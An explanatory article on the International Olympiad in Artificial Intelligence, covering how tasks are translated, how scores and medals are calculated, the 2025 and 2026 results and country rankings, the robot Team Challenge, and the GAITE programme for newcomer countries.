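Contestants may read the tasks in their own language, and their team leaders are responsible for translating them. In Beijing, each leader got a laptop with the English text and a translation website. For languages the website did not support, IOAI supplied a GPT-4 draft for the leader to correct. Leaders who shared a language could work together. Contestants had the English original on screen and all the translations on paper.

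Machine translation saves typing, but someone who knows the subject still has to check the result. Russian, for example, often uses the same word for accuracy and precision, which are different measures of success, so a student who confuses them may spend two hours improving the wrong one.

Leaders could not add explanations or hints to the translations. IOAI published the translations after the contest, so other teams could look for violations and report them. The quarantine that keeps leaders from tipping off students was stricter in Astana than in Beijing.

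| | Beijing 2025 | Astana 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice session | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Translation | From three hours before the contest | From four hours to one hour before the contest |
| Team leaders' quarantine | Until the end of the translation session | Until half an hour after the start |
| Tasks on the second day | Two or three under the rules, three in practice | Three |

Contestants in Beijing could use their phones until they entered the hall. Under the Beijing quarantine rule, a leader in Astana who finished translating at eight could have contacted students for up to 45 minutes before they had to be in the hall. An earlier version of the Astana timetable, IOAI's *Schedule*, had translation running until nine o'clock. The organisers moved it an hour earlier and added the quarantine, which left time for delays and prevented such contact, but leaders had to get up even earlier.

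### The tasks of the two days

On 4 August the contestants got three tasks that developed the themes of the At-home round, and on 6 August three new ones. IOAI undertook to publish all six with their data within six weeks of the event, and its call for 2027 tasks now links to them. For companies that wanted to test their AI systems beforehand, IOAI's *AI Model Track* recommended the Beijing tasks as similar in nature. These were the six from 2025:

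| Day | Task | Set by |
|---|---|---|
| First | Radar | Team from Peking University |
| First | Chicken Counting | Team from Shenzhen University |
| First | Concepts | Alham Aji |
| Second | Restroom Icon Matching | Team from Beihang University |
| Second | Antique Painting Authentication | Dong Yixi, DP Technology |
| Second | Pixel Efficiency | Kirill Fedyanin |

The contest task Chicken Counting differed greatly from its practice version, which was about forecasting weather from satellite data. Four of the six tasks came from universities or a company in China, the host country. Confidentiality is especially important because the setters may know people who coach the home team. For 2027, the ISC has invited proposals from researchers worldwide and offers successful authors of complete tasks a place on the jury.

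The ISC's first criterion in the call is "hammer resistance", meaning that a standard method that works on everything, or sheer computing power, should not be enough to solve a task. The ISC also wants tasks that require several separate insights and give credit for partial solutions. These criteria suit a contest for students of very different abilities, because a beginner can earn points by improving a little on the baseline, while the strongest students still have something to discover in the fifth hour.

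### A task worked through: Concepts

In Concepts, the third task in Beijing, the student's program gave hints from which a language model had to guess a word. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), an unofficial write-up in an IOAI solution repository, describes the rules. The student received a fixed list of hints, such as Box, Weapon, Society and Fire, a list of possible words, and the target word from that list. The program had to return four sequences of at most ten hints. The language model, running on the judging server, then output its ten best guesses. The score depended on whether the target was among them and on the model's confidence in it.

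A hint is useful only if it fits the target better than it fits the other words on the list. The obvious method, choosing the hints closest in meaning to the target, fails because it ignores those other words. This method uses embeddings, which represent each word as a series of numbers, with similar series for words with related meanings. The program measures the distance from every hint to the target and takes the ten nearest.

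Suppose the target is "oven" and the guesser can also choose "candle", "volcano" or "suitcase". The numbers below show how well each hint fits each word. Both the numbers and the hint Heat are invented.

| Hint | Candle | Volcano | Oven | Suitcase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heat | 7 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Fire | 9 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Heat and Fire are the closest hints to "oven", so the obvious method picks those two. A simple guesser might multiply the numbers for each word and divide by the total for all the words. With Heat alone, "oven" gets 7 out of 23, or 30 per cent. Adding Fire gives 63 for "candle", 72 for "volcano", 42 for "oven" and 1 for "suitcase", so the share of "oven" falls to 24 per cent even though the extra hint was true.

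"Box" describes an oven poorly, but it rules out candles and volcanoes. With "Heat" and "Box" together, the products are 7, 8, 28 and 9, and "oven" reaches 54 per cent, because each hint rules out the rivals that the other leaves in place.

A better program therefore tests hints on its own guesser. Students could use pretrained language models with fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), such as Meta's OPT-125M. The program gives the small model a sequence of hints and reads off the probability of every word on the list. It can't try every sequence, because 100 hints can form about 6 × 10^19 ordered sequences of ten. But it can find the best single hint, keep it, find the best second hint to go with it, and so on up to ten, which takes 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 tests for each target word. It should stop early if no further hint raises the target's probability, since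 a sequence may be shorter than ten.

This greedy search can still miss a good pair whose members are both weak alone. Beam search, which keeps the five or ten best sequences at each step, reduces the risk but takes correspondingly more computing time.

A harder problem is that the small model may not react to hints in the same way as the guesser on the server. A sequence that works because of a quirk in OPT-125M could be worthless there. The student can average the probabilities from two different small models, then use the feedback on submissions to check whether the improvement carries over. Having four sequences can also help. If the best one counts, they should differ from one another so that one misjudgement does not spoil all four. If the average counts, variety for its own sake only brings in weaker sequences.

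Scoring by confidence rewards each of these steps. A simple right-or-wrong score would also reward moving "oven" from third place to first, but only the confidence score rewards raising its share from 54 to 80 per cent. The solution repository describes one approach, credited to Australia and Brazil, that earns about 16 points out of 100. This is a real improvement, since zero on the scale is the baseline's level. The task also meets the ISC's criterion of hammer resistance, because the size limit prevents students from simply using a bigger model.

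### What the syllabus covers and leaves out

About ten months before Astana, IOAI (2025) issued the 2026 syllabus, a three-page list of 60 subtopics, each marked as theory, practice or both. Theory means understanding how a method works, and practice means knowing when to use it and how to apply it in code. IOAI's example is Adam, a popular procedure for adjusting a model's numbers during training. Contestants should know when to use Adam but need not fully understand how it works.

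| Part of the syllabus | Practice only | Both | Theory only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Programming, classical methods and data | 14 | 10 | 1 |
| Neural networks | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| Computer vision | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Language and audio | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 35 | 24 | 1 |

More than half of the subtopics are practice only, and just one, underfitting and overfitting, is theory only. Contestants need theory mainly for the older and more basic material, such as linear regression, decision trees and backpropagation, which calculates how each number in a network contributes to the network's errors. For image generators, speech recognition and object detection, they only have to be able to use the models. This division suits school students, who can learn to adapt an image generator in an afternoon but would need university mathematics to follow its derivation.

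Mathematics has no heading of its own, although understanding backpropagation requires derivatives. The algorithms and data structures that make up most of the informatics olympiad are also missing, as is AI ethics, which the students in Astana learned about in a UNESCO lecture. Contestants have to repair incomplete data, but they don't decide what data to collect or who should label it. In professional work, those decisions often matter more than the choice of model.

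IOAI treats every topic not on the syllabus as excluded. The most notable omission is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. One would expect to use this method for the delivery robot in the At-home round, but a student could stay within the syllabus by finding good routes with an ordinary route-finding program and training a network on the correct move for each square. In June, however, IOAI listed reinforcement learning and AI agents among the subjects on which teams might want help with technical preparation, so a team that followed only the syllabus may have felt less well prepared than one that read more widely.

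The ISC has asked for more theoretical tasks in 2027, including some that students solve with pen and paper. These would require students to work out derivatives by hand, whereas in code they can run backpropagation with one library call without being able to explain it.

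## From task scores to medals and country rankings

The six tasks in Astana had little in common. On the first day, according to AI Alliance's *For the third consecutive year, the Russian high school team* (2026), contestants worked with audio, controlled robots in a virtual environment and searched for words by meaning. On the second day they made hidden changes to images to mislead a computer-vision model, built a detector for text written by language models, and generated versions of the Olympiad's logo. A jury might judge the detector by its F1 score and the altered images by how many fool the model. It can't just add these results, because a score of 0.80 may be excellent on one task and poor on another. IOAI therefore converts every result into points on a common scale.

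### From results to points

The method described here is the one IOAI used in Beijing in 2025. For Astana it issued new *Contest Rules*, which may differ in detail, but the number of medallists in 2026 fits the Beijing thresholds. The formula is:

points = 100 × (result − baseline) / (maximum − baseline)

The result is the contestant's raw score on the test dataset, and the baseline is the score of the simple solution that usually comes with the task. If the baseline is 0.62, the maximum is 0.90 and a contestant scores 0.80, the contestant has covered 0.18 of the 0.28 between the baseline and the maximum, which gives about 64 points. A contestant who submits the baseline solution unchanged gets zero.

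The maximum is either 90 per cent of the score of a nearly optimal solution written by the ISC or the best score any contestant achieved, whichever is larger. A maximum of 0.90 could therefore mean that the best contestant reached 0.90, or that the committee's solution was perfect and no contestant got above 0.90.

In IOAI's own example, the baseline is 60 per cent accurate, the committee's solution 95 per cent and the best contestant's solution 90 per cent. Ninety per cent of 95 is 85.5, which is less than 90, so the best contestant's accuracy sets the maximum. A contestant with 85 per cent accuracy then gets 25/30 of the points, or 83.33.

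The committee's solution matters most on tasks where almost everyone does poorly. If the baseline is 0.62 and the best contestant scores 0.64, a scale that ended at the best contestant's result would award 100 points for a tiny improvement. With a committee solution at 0.90, the scale ends at 0.81 and the same contestant gets about 11 points.

This protection fails when the baseline is strong, because IOAI takes the 10 per cent off the committee's whole score instead of off its improvement over the baseline. If the baseline is 0.88 and the committee's solution scores 0.95, the discounted score is 0.855, below the baseline. The best contestant then gets 100 points, however small their improvement over the baseline. Task setters can avoid the problem by supplying a weaker baseline or choosing a measure that leaves more room above it.

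Each task is worth 100 points, which some tasks divide among several subtasks. The jury adds the subtask scores and rounds the sum to two decimal places. With six tasks, the maximum score is 600. The Times of Central Asia reported that the combined score from both days decided the medals in Astana.

### How one contestant can change everyone's points

The best result can set the maximum, so one exceptional contestant can lower everyone else's points. In an invented example, two contestants, Anna and Ben, attempt the first task. The baseline is again 0.62 and the committee's solution scores 0.90, so the maximum cannot fall below 0.81.

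| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Result on the first task | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Points if the best contestant reaches 0.82 | 90.0 | 50.0 |
| Points if the best contestant reaches 0.90 | 64.3 | 35.7 |
| Points on the second task | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| Total in the first case | 130.0 | 125.0 |
| Total in the second case | 104.3 | 110.7 |

Anna is ahead as long as the best score on the first task stays at 0.82. If a third contestant reaches 0.90, Ben overtakes her, although neither has changed their code. The new maximum in effect makes the first task count for less, cutting Anna's lead on it from 40 points to about 29, while Ben's lead on the second task stays at 35.

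Medals depend on rank, so a general fall in points does not affect who wins them. But a shift like the one between Anna and Ben can matter to students close to a medal threshold. IOAI could avoid such shifts by fixing the maximum in advance at the committee's score. It would then have to either cap students who beat the committee at 100 points, leaving their extra work unrewarded, or let one task be worth more than 100. Both options have drawbacks, and the present rule at least keeps every task within the same limits for the best contestants.

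IOAI (2026) ranked AI systems separately from the students in Astana and measured each system's result on a task against the best AI result on that task, so the AI systems could not affect the students' points.

Under the 2025 rules, only a team leader could submit an appeal, and the International Jury's review could lower the score as well as raise it. If a successful appeal changes the best result on a task, it also changes the points of contestants who did not appeal.

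### Medals for half the contestants

After the contest, IOAI ranks contestants by total score and sets three medal thresholds. The gold threshold is the highest score that gives at least one-twelfth of the contestants a gold medal. The silver threshold does the same for a quarter of the contestants, counting gold and silver together, and the bronze threshold for half of them, counting all three. The numbers of gold, silver and bronze medals are therefore in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3.

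With 466 contestants, one-twelfth is 38.8, so IOAI would have to award 39 golds. A quarter is 116.5, so 117 contestants would receive gold or silver, which makes 78 silvers. Half is 233, so the remaining 116 medals would be bronze. Students who tie at a threshold all receive the higher medal, so the numbers can be slightly larger.

| Contestants | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Medals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
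| 284 (Beijing) | 24 | 47 | 71 | 142 |
| 440 | 37 | 73 | 110 | 220 |
| 466 | 39 | 78 | 116 | 233 |

The Beijing row is also the actual result, as the organisers awarded exactly these numbers in 2025.

For Astana, the number of prize cups implies 220 medallists. That is half of the 440 contestants, from 95 countries and territories, that AI Singapore's *International Olympiad in AI* reports for the Individual Contest. Singapore's Ministry of Education gives the same figures in *Singapore Students Win 13 Gold Medals, 13 Silver Medals, 8 Bronze Medals* (2026). The whole Olympiad had 466 contestants, for which the rule would give 233 medallists, but the rule counts only students who competed on at least one day of the Individual Contest.

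The remaining 26 students and 13 countries probably belong to GAITE, because the match between 220 cups and half of 440 is too exact to be a coincidence. Nobody can enter both contests, since they run in the same hours, and the best GAITE students receive separate awards instead of medals. The country count fits less well, since 13 countries would have sent an average of only two students each, and IOAI's June list included just seven GAITE countries. Some may have joined late with small teams.

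The lower number also changes the comparison with Beijing. Singapore's Ministry of Education (2025) makes clear that the 284 students of 2025 were those in the Individual Contest. The often-quoted growth of 64 per cent therefore compares everyone in Astana with only the medal contestants in Beijing. The Individual Contest grew by 55 per cent, from 284 to 440 students.

Even so, AI Alliance is probably right that IOAI is now the second-largest science olympiad by number of students. Singapore's Ministry of Education counts 666 participants at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, 375 in informatics, 363 in chemistry and 302 in biology. For physics it gives only "over 400", so physics is the only other contest that might have been larger than IOAI, which had 440.

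This growth makes medal counts hard to compare from year to year. Every twelve additional contestants add one gold medal, regardless of their ability. A contestant in Beijing had to finish in the top 24 to win gold, while in Astana 37th place was enough. Many of the additional contestants came from countries with little experience, so strong countries could expect more golds without getting any better.

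Students who miss a medal can receive an honourable mention. Under the 2025 rules, they qualify if, on at least one of the two days, fewer than half of the contestants scored higher than they did. The rule helps a student who does well on the prepared themes of the first day but makes no progress on the new problems of the second, or the reverse.

### The winners in Astana

Artem Gorokhov of Russia came first, Dauzhan Beketov of Kazakhstan second and Shao Zixi of China third, according to DKNews.kz. At the previous olympiad, in Beijing, the top three contestants received trophies as well as medals. Gorokhov is in tenth grade at a St Petersburg school specialising in physics and mathematics. Russian schools have eleven grades, so he may be able to compete again. Beketov, from Almaty, is the first Kazakh student to finish in the top three.

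Russia ranked first among countries, followed by China, Poland and Romania. Kazakhstan came sixth with eight medals, according to DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall*.

| Country | Astana 2026 | Beijing 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 7 gold, 1 bronze | 6 gold, 1 silver, 1 bronze |
| China | Second place | 4 silver, 3 bronze |
| Poland | 4 gold, 4 silver | 3 gold, 3 silver, 1 bronze |
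| Romania | 8 medals | 1 gold, 4 silver, 3 bronze |
| Kazakhstan | 2 gold, 2 silver, 4 bronze | 3 gold, 1 silver, 3 bronze |
| Vietnam | 7 medals | 3 gold, 1 silver, 3 bronze |
| Singapore | 1 gold, 3 silver, 3 bronze | 2 gold, 5 silver |
| Iran | 1 gold, 2 silver, 1 bronze | 2 silver, 2 bronze |
| Kyrgyzstan | 1 gold, 1 silver | 1 bronze |
| Türkiye | 3 silver | 3 silver, 1 bronze |
| Philippines | 1 silver, 3 bronze | No team |

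AI Alliance ranks China second but does not list its medals. If the ranking counts golds first and silvers second, China won at least five golds and no more than Russia's seven. Four golds would not have put it ahead of Poland, which won four golds and four silvers, because a country can have at most eight contestants. Even five golds would be a large improvement on Beijing, where China won none.

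Some smaller delegations also did well. PressTV's *Iran wins four medals at 2026 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports Iran's first gold in the two years that the olympiad has awarded individual medals. Kyrgyzstan went from a single bronze to a gold and a silver, according to Kabar's *Кыргызстандык окуучулар ЖИ боюнча эл аралык олимпиадада 2 медаль жеңди* (2026). TÜBİTAK reports three silvers for Türkiye.

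The Philippines took part for the first time, and all four of its students won medals, as AlphaGalileo's *Philippines bags silver, bronze medals in int’l AI Olympiad debut* reports. The country had placed third in the Northern Eurasian contest in May. That result was a good sign that it would win medals in Astana, but it predicted the country rankings poorly, because China and Poland finished far ahead of the Philippines there.

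Hosting brought no obvious advantage. China won no gold at home in 2025, although Chinese setters wrote most of the tasks. Kazakhstan won one fewer gold in Astana than in Beijing, even though 13 more were awarded. All eight of its students won medals, up from seven the year before.

### Is there an official country ranking?

IOAI awards medals and trophies to students in the Individual Contest. Under the 2025 rules, teams can win trophies only in the Team Challenge. DKNews.kz reports that Kazakhstan placed sixth but calls the standings unofficial.

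IOAI does publish results by country, however, and its page of materials from Beijing links to "official medal tables and country results". Each country's medal count is therefore official, and anyone can rank the countries by it. But the contest has no prize for the top country, so calling it "champion" goes beyond the official results.

Without an agreed method for ranking countries, each country can pick the one that suits it. After the Beijing olympiad, El.kz's *Kazakh school students win 7 medals at International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* reported that Kazakhstan shared second place with Poland, India and Vietnam. All four won three golds, so this is true if only golds count. If silvers break the tie, Poland is second, India is third, and Kazakhstan and Vietnam share fourth place.

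### Golds, all medals or scores

Newspapers usually rank countries by golds and use silvers and bronzes only to break ties. They could instead count all medals equally, or give three points for gold, two for silver and one for bronze. The results from Beijing show how much this choice matters.

| Country | Place by golds | Place by all medals | Points (3-2-1) | Place by points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
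| Russia | 1 | 1= | 21 | 1 |
| Poland | 2 | 3= | 16 | 2= |
| India | 3 | 8= | 14 | 4= |
| Kazakhstan | 4= | 3= | 14 | 4= |
| Vietnam | 4= | 3= | 14 | 4= |
| Singapore | 6 | 3= | 16 | 2= |
| Romania | 7 | 1= | 14 | 4= |
| China | 11 | 3= | 11 | 8 |

Romania moves from seventh place to joint first when all medals count equally, and China from eleventh to joint third. India drops from third to joint eighth. Only Russia is first in all three rankings, though it shares first place by total medals.

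In Astana, the medal total separates the leaders even less. Russia, Poland, Romania and Kazakhstan all won eight medals, the most a country can win, so this method ties the first-placed team with the sixth. It also favours countries that can afford a second team. If Iran and the Philippines each sent one team, neither could have won more than four medals.

The third method is to add up the contestants' scores. This uses more information than counting medals, because a gold medallist with 550 points counts for more than one who barely reached the gold threshold. Ranking countries by total score can give a different order from ranking them by golds, but for some pairs of countries the medals alone are enough to determine which ranks higher.

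Take Russia and Poland. Let g, s and b be the average scores of gold, silver and bronze medallists, and assume for simplicity that both countries' medallists score about average for their medal. Russia's total is then 7g + b and Poland's is 4g + 4s. Russia is ahead if 3g + b is greater than 4s, which is the same as:

3 × (g − s) > s − b

Russia therefore leads as long as the gap between gold and silver medallists is more than a third of the gap between silver and bronze medallists. That condition is very likely to hold, because scores usually spread out towards the top of a ranking. Russia also had the overall winner. Poland would lead only if its gold medallists were unusually strong or its silver medallists had narrowly missed gold.

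Kazakhstan stays ahead of Singapore on the same assumption because it has one more gold and one more bronze, while Singapore has one more silver and a student without a medal.

Comparing averages instead of totals changes the order again. If Iran sent four students, as it did to Beijing, its average was (g + 2s + b)/4. Kazakhstan's was (g + s + 2b)/4, which is lower because it has a b in place of one s. Kazakhstan ranks above Iran by golds, but Iran's students were probably stronger on average.

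The average is the fairest of these measures for comparing the strength of national teams, at least when they have the same number of students. It favors smaller teams, because a country that sends only its four best students will usually have a higher average than one that sends eight.

### Did Russia win three times?

AI Alliance helped train the Russian team and has an interest in presenting it as a three-time champion. The claim holds for 2025 and 2026. HSE University confirms that the team won six golds, one silver and one bronze in Beijing in 2025, twice as many golds as any other country. Its seven golds in Astana are also consistent with the claim.

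The first win, in Burgas in 2024, went to Letovo, a team entered under the name of a Moscow school. IOAI's *2024 Results & awards* lists no team called Russia. Letovo won the Scientific Round with a score of 99.04. Poland's first team was second with 75.93, followed by two teams from Singapore. Medals went to whole teams that year, and these four won the only golds.

| Country or team | Golds | Best team | Sum of teams | Average |
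|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Letovo | 1 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Poland | 1 | 75.9 | 125.5 | 62.8 |
| Singapore | 2 | 68.3 | 133.2 | 66.6 |
| Hungary | 0 | 64.7 | 127.6 | 63.8 |
| China | 0 | 60.2 | 114.3 | 57.1 |

Ranking countries by gold medals makes Russia the winner in 2025 and 2026, and Singapore the winner in Burgas. Singapore also had the highest combined team score there, followed by Hungary and Poland. Both methods put Letovo at a disadvantage because it had only one team and the others had two. Letovo won by a wide margin when ranked by best team score or average team score.

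In the Practical Round, Letovo came tenth and Bulgaria's first team won. IOAI also gave special awards for exceptional performance, with Letovo first, Poland's first team second and Hungary's first team third. One can reasonably say that a Russian team won the main scientific contest in 2024. But that was a win for a single team under a school's name, so "overall champion three years running" wrongly suggests three victories of the same kind.

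### Why Russia leads

The Russian team's backers offer several explanations for its victories. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive who chairs the AI Alliance's supervisory board, sees them as a sign that Russian AI is highly developed. The Alliance's chief executive, Valeria Vorobyova, credits a system that finds talented students early and trains them to world level. The Alliance also points to the two months of individual training before the olympiad.

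Vedyakhin's explanation is the weakest, because the results of eight school students are a poor measure of a country's companies and laboratories. The United States is home to many of the world's leading AI companies, yet its eight students won no golds in Beijing. China also won no golds there but came second a year later, and its AI industry can't have changed that much in twelve months.

Wide participation does not explain the lead either. Brazil, with by far the largest national olympiad, won only two bronzes in Beijing.

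The case for selection and training is better. HSE University reports that two of Russia's gold medallists from Beijing and its silver medallist finished school in 2025 and enrolled at the university. At least three of the eight places in Astana therefore went to new students, and the team still won one more gold than in Beijing. The seven gold medallists in Astana came from six schools in five cities. These facts are consistent with selection that works across the country, and they suggest that the success did not all come from one exceptional year group or one famous school.

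It is harder to tell how much the final training added. Russia chose students who had already done well in many hours of competition, so they would probably have been among the favourites even without coaching in June and July. Kazakhstan also prepared its students for a year, according to DKNews.kz, and won two golds. Both the programmes and the students who entered them may have differed in quality, and medals alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

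The individual task scores would allow a better test of whether coaching on the practice tasks was decisive. The At-home round fell in the middle of Russia's two months of training, and its themes returned on the first day but not on the second. If the coaching was decisive, Russian students should have led by more on the first day than on the second. An equal lead on both days would point to more general skill, whether they acquired it in training or already had it.

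Luck can't explain why Russia is so far above the average country. If each of its eight students had only a one-in-twelve chance of gold, the chance of seven or more golds would be about one in five million. But luck can easily decide the order among the best teams. A team whose students each have a 70 per cent chance of gold will win seven or eight golds about a quarter of the time and five or fewer about 45 per cent of the time. Two equally strong teams could therefore finish with seven golds and five.

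## The robot contest and the contest with hints

In Astana, IOAI awarded medals only in the Individual Contest. It also ran the Team Challenge, which every team entered, and the GAITE contest, which a few newcomers took instead of the Individual Contest. Both had their own prizes.

### From an album cover to a factory

The Team Challenge takes a different form every year. In Burgas in 2024, when it was called the Practical Round, Bulgaria's first team won it with an album cover and a music video for a pop song.

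The Beijing organisers replaced the music video with a task called "Future Factory". Galbot, a Chinese robot maker, wrote it with Beijing National Day School, which hosted the Olympiad. Teams developed their solutions in a simulated smart factory, and the organisers then tested the ten best teams' solutions on real hardware, according to RT's *Russian teens sweep gold at global AI contest* (2025). Poland's two teams came first and third, and a Russian team came second. HSE University calls the Russian prize a silver medal, but under the 2025 rules the three best teams receive trophies.

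Poland's placings are easy to mix up. Polskie Radio's *Polish students excel at the international AI Olympics* (2026) also gives Poland second and thirteenth place in the "team competition" in Burgas. These must be from the Scientific Round, which was also a team contest that year.

Robots are easier to judge than music videos or album covers, because jurors are unlikely to disagree about whether a robot has put a part in the right box. A robot contest also tests skills closer to those of the Individual Contest, such as recognising objects in camera images.

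### The four rounds of 2026

For Astana, IOAI kept the Galbot robots and planned four rounds.

| Round | Time | Teams | Where the code ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | From 10 July | All | At home |
| Simulation | 3 August, five hours | All | Simulator |
| Practice | 4–6 August | Ten best | Robots |
| Final | 7 August, 9:00–12:00 | Ten best | Robots at Alem.ai |

The preparation round began with an online meeting on how to get started. The round overlapped with the At-home round for the Individual Contest for five days in July. IOAI planned a review of results and complaints from both rounds for 22 July.

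With more than 120 registered teams, only about one in twelve could reach the final, compared with about one in eight in Beijing. The simulation round was the only practical way to choose among so many. At ten minutes each on a single robot, 120 teams would take twenty hours. A simulator can run on many computers at once, and a simulated crash doesn't damage a robot.

Under the 2025 rules, the members of a team sit together and may talk to each other but not to anyone outside the hall. The task is in English only. Team leaders translate the tasks for the Individual Contest but not this one, though students may use a translation website. Teams with good English therefore have a small advantage, and so do full teams of four, which can divide the work.

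The ten finalists had little time with the robots. In the late-July version of its timetable, IOAI planned to announce their names between 17:00 and 19:00 on 4 August. That left them the rest of that evening, the free time between an excursion, a lecture and sports on 5 August, and the hours after the second medal contest ended at 15:00 on 6 August. A student with a chance of gold had to decide whether to spend the evening before that contest working on a robot or resting.

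According to Astana Hub's preview, teams were to program the robots at the final and present their solutions to an international jury. If the ten teams took turns on one robot, each had at most 18 minutes, including the presentation, though they would have had more time with several robots.

Scoring varies by task, and teams learn it from the task statement. The presentation suggests that the jury in Astana may have considered how a team solved the problem as well as how its robot performed. Teams could appeal, but the late-July timetable allowed only half an hour for this after the final, because the closing ceremony was the same afternoon.

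The 2026 winners are harder to establish than those of 2025. Polskie Radio lists Poland's team placings in Beijing and Burgas but none for Astana, so Poland probably won no trophy there. AI Alliance doesn't mention a Russian placing either, but this is weaker evidence because its report focuses on the individual medals.

### What a team has to program

A factory task like the one in Beijing involves several steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the rest. Suppose a robot has to fetch a part from a shelf and put it in a box. The program first finds the part in the camera image. It then converts the part's place in the image into a position in the room, which requires the camera's exact position and direction. Next it plans a path for the arm that avoids the shelf. When the arm reaches the part, the program closes the gripper, checks that the part is in it, and drives the robot to the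 box.

Students can solve the first step by training a model, much as they would for the diseased leaves. Most of the other steps are geometry and ordinary programming, so a team whose members are all good at training models may do worse than a team that includes one student who has built robots before.

The audio and robot tasks on the first day of the Individual Contest were separate from this. Each student did them alone, and the robots existed only in software.

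### Why code that works in simulation can fail on a robot

A simulator calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. The accuracy of its results depends on its assumptions about weight, friction, light and the robot's parts, and small errors in these assumptions add up.

For example, a gripper that opens to 10 centimetres can be off by one centimetre on either side when it closes on a box 8 centimetres wide. If the simulator supplies the box's exact position, every grasp succeeds. On a real robot, the program has to estimate the position from a camera image. The numbers below are invented and assume that the errors in this estimate follow a bell curve.

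| Typical error | One grasp succeeds | Ten in a row succeed |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (simulation) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 cm | 95% | 63% |
| 1 cm | 68% | 2% |

Half a centimetre more error makes the robot almost certain to fail on at least one of ten boxes. But the team can program the robot to notice an empty gripper, take a new picture and try again. With the larger error, allowing up to three attempts per box raises the chance of getting all ten from 2 to 72 per cent.

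Retrying helps only if the error changes from one picture to the next. If the camera sits two centimetres to the left of where the program assumes it is, the gripper will miss in the same direction every time. The team can correct this in a minute by changing one number, but only after watching the real robot miss. The practice round therefore matters a lot, and finalists with more time on the robots would have a considerable advantage.

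Delay causes similar trouble. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels ten centimetres in a fifth of a second, so a program that takes that long to process a picture steers by an old position. Driving more slowly reduces the error but takes longer.

Teams can prepare for some of these problems before they touch a robot by varying the friction, lighting and object weight from one simulated run to the next, so that a program that depends on one exact value fails early. Professional teams face the same difficulties. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* reports that dropped objects and failed grasps were part of the challenge at another 2026 contest, where researchers had physical robots fetch products in a mock supermarket.

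### Who can enter GAITE

GAITE teams enter the Team Challenge on the same terms as everyone else and can win its trophies, but they compete in a different contest on the two medal days.

The programme began after the Burgas olympiad. In IOAI's *National Olympiad in AI (NOAI)*, the organisers recall that while looking for new members they noticed countries that had taken part in almost no international olympiads in any subject. Elena Marinova proposed GAITE to help them, and the Board approved it in 2024. That November, IOAI (2024) announced three regional hubs, one in Rwanda, one in Brazil and one shared by China and Japan. Serbia later became the hub for the Adriatic region. Countries can register through a hub. Two government ministries run the Rwandan hub with Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments.

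IOAI's documents are inconsistent about who may enter GAITE. The regulations open it to countries that have not taken part in IOAI before, which must mean the main contest, because otherwise no country could enter GAITE twice. IOAI's page about the programme leaves the choice to each country. GAITE's stated purpose is to help countries with little olympiad history join "on an equal footing", so a country new to IOAI but with strong mathematics and informatics teams would qualify under the regulations even though the programme is not meant for it.

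Each country may send one team to GAITE, while the main contest allows two. A country can choose its students however it likes at first, but should have a national selection process by the end of its time in GAITE. It may stay for at most five years and cannot return once it has moved to the main contest.

### Hints and awards

IOAI briefly described GAITE 2026 as the main competition plus hints. The 2025 rules show a somewhat larger difference, at least in Beijing. On the first day, GAITE students got tasks similar to those of the Individual Contest and could ask for hints. On the second day, the tasks were simpler, again with hints available.

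The Beijing task collection lists three tasks written for GAITE: Resonance Elf, Combinatorial Word Segmentation and Synthetic Speech Detector. A teacher or researcher at Beijing Navigation School wrote Resonance Elf, and Li Yulin of Microsoft wrote the other two. The numbering suggests that Resonance Elf replaced Concepts, the word-guessing task, and GAITE students probably shared the other two first-day tasks with the main contest.

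The rules do not specify how much a hint lowers a contestant's score. In 2025, IOAI promised to explain before the contest how hints would affect the score. Without a penalty, everyone would take every hint and the task would simply become easier, but a very large penalty would stop anyone from asking, including students who are stuck.

Suppose taking a hint reduces a student's score on a task by 20 per cent. A student who has 30 points and could reach 70 with the hint would end up with 56, so the hint is worth taking. A student who has 65 points and could reach 75 would end up with 60, and would do better without it. This kind of deduction gives the most help to the students who need it most, without putting them ahead of those who found the idea themselves. Students also have to judge when to ask, because a hint taken in the first hour leaves far more time to use it than one taken in the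 sixth.

GAITE has its own scoreboard, and its awards use the same thresholds as the medals. The top twelfth of students receive a Level One award, the top quarter at least Level Two, and the top half at least Level Three.

### How many took part in 2026

The 26 students who were in Astana but not in the Individual Contest were probably all in GAITE. The final medal count supports the figure of 26, since the 37 golds, 73 silvers and 110 bronzes reported by AlphaGalileo are exactly what the medal rule gives for 440 contestants.

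With up to four students per team and one team per country, the 26 students must have come from at least seven countries, which is the number of GAITE countries on IOAI's June list. The final country counts suggest there were thirteen, though some of the 108 countries may have registered without competing. In June, IOAI was still letting countries switch between the two contests.

GAITE therefore had between seven and thirteen countries and about 6 per cent of the students. With 26 students, the thresholds would produce three Level One awards, four Level Two and six Level Three.

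### A fair start or a second tier

The argument for GAITE is that beginners can get stuck in the main contest. A student who cannot improve on the baseline solution there gets zero points, and may spend six hours on three tasks without learning why nothing worked. In GAITE, a hint can help that student make progress. GAITE students also compete against others who have had little coaching, and half of GAITE students receive an award, which may help their organisers find money and volunteers for the next year.

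But a GAITE student cannot win a medal, however well they do. Their country chose the contest months earlier, perhaps before it knew how good its students were, and if it moves to the main contest two years later, students now in their last year of school will not benefit. Because GAITE has a separate scoreboard, it is also hard to tell how far its best students are from a bronze medal. IOAI could reduce this problem by showing where GAITE students who took no hints on the shared first-day tasks would have ranked in the main contest.

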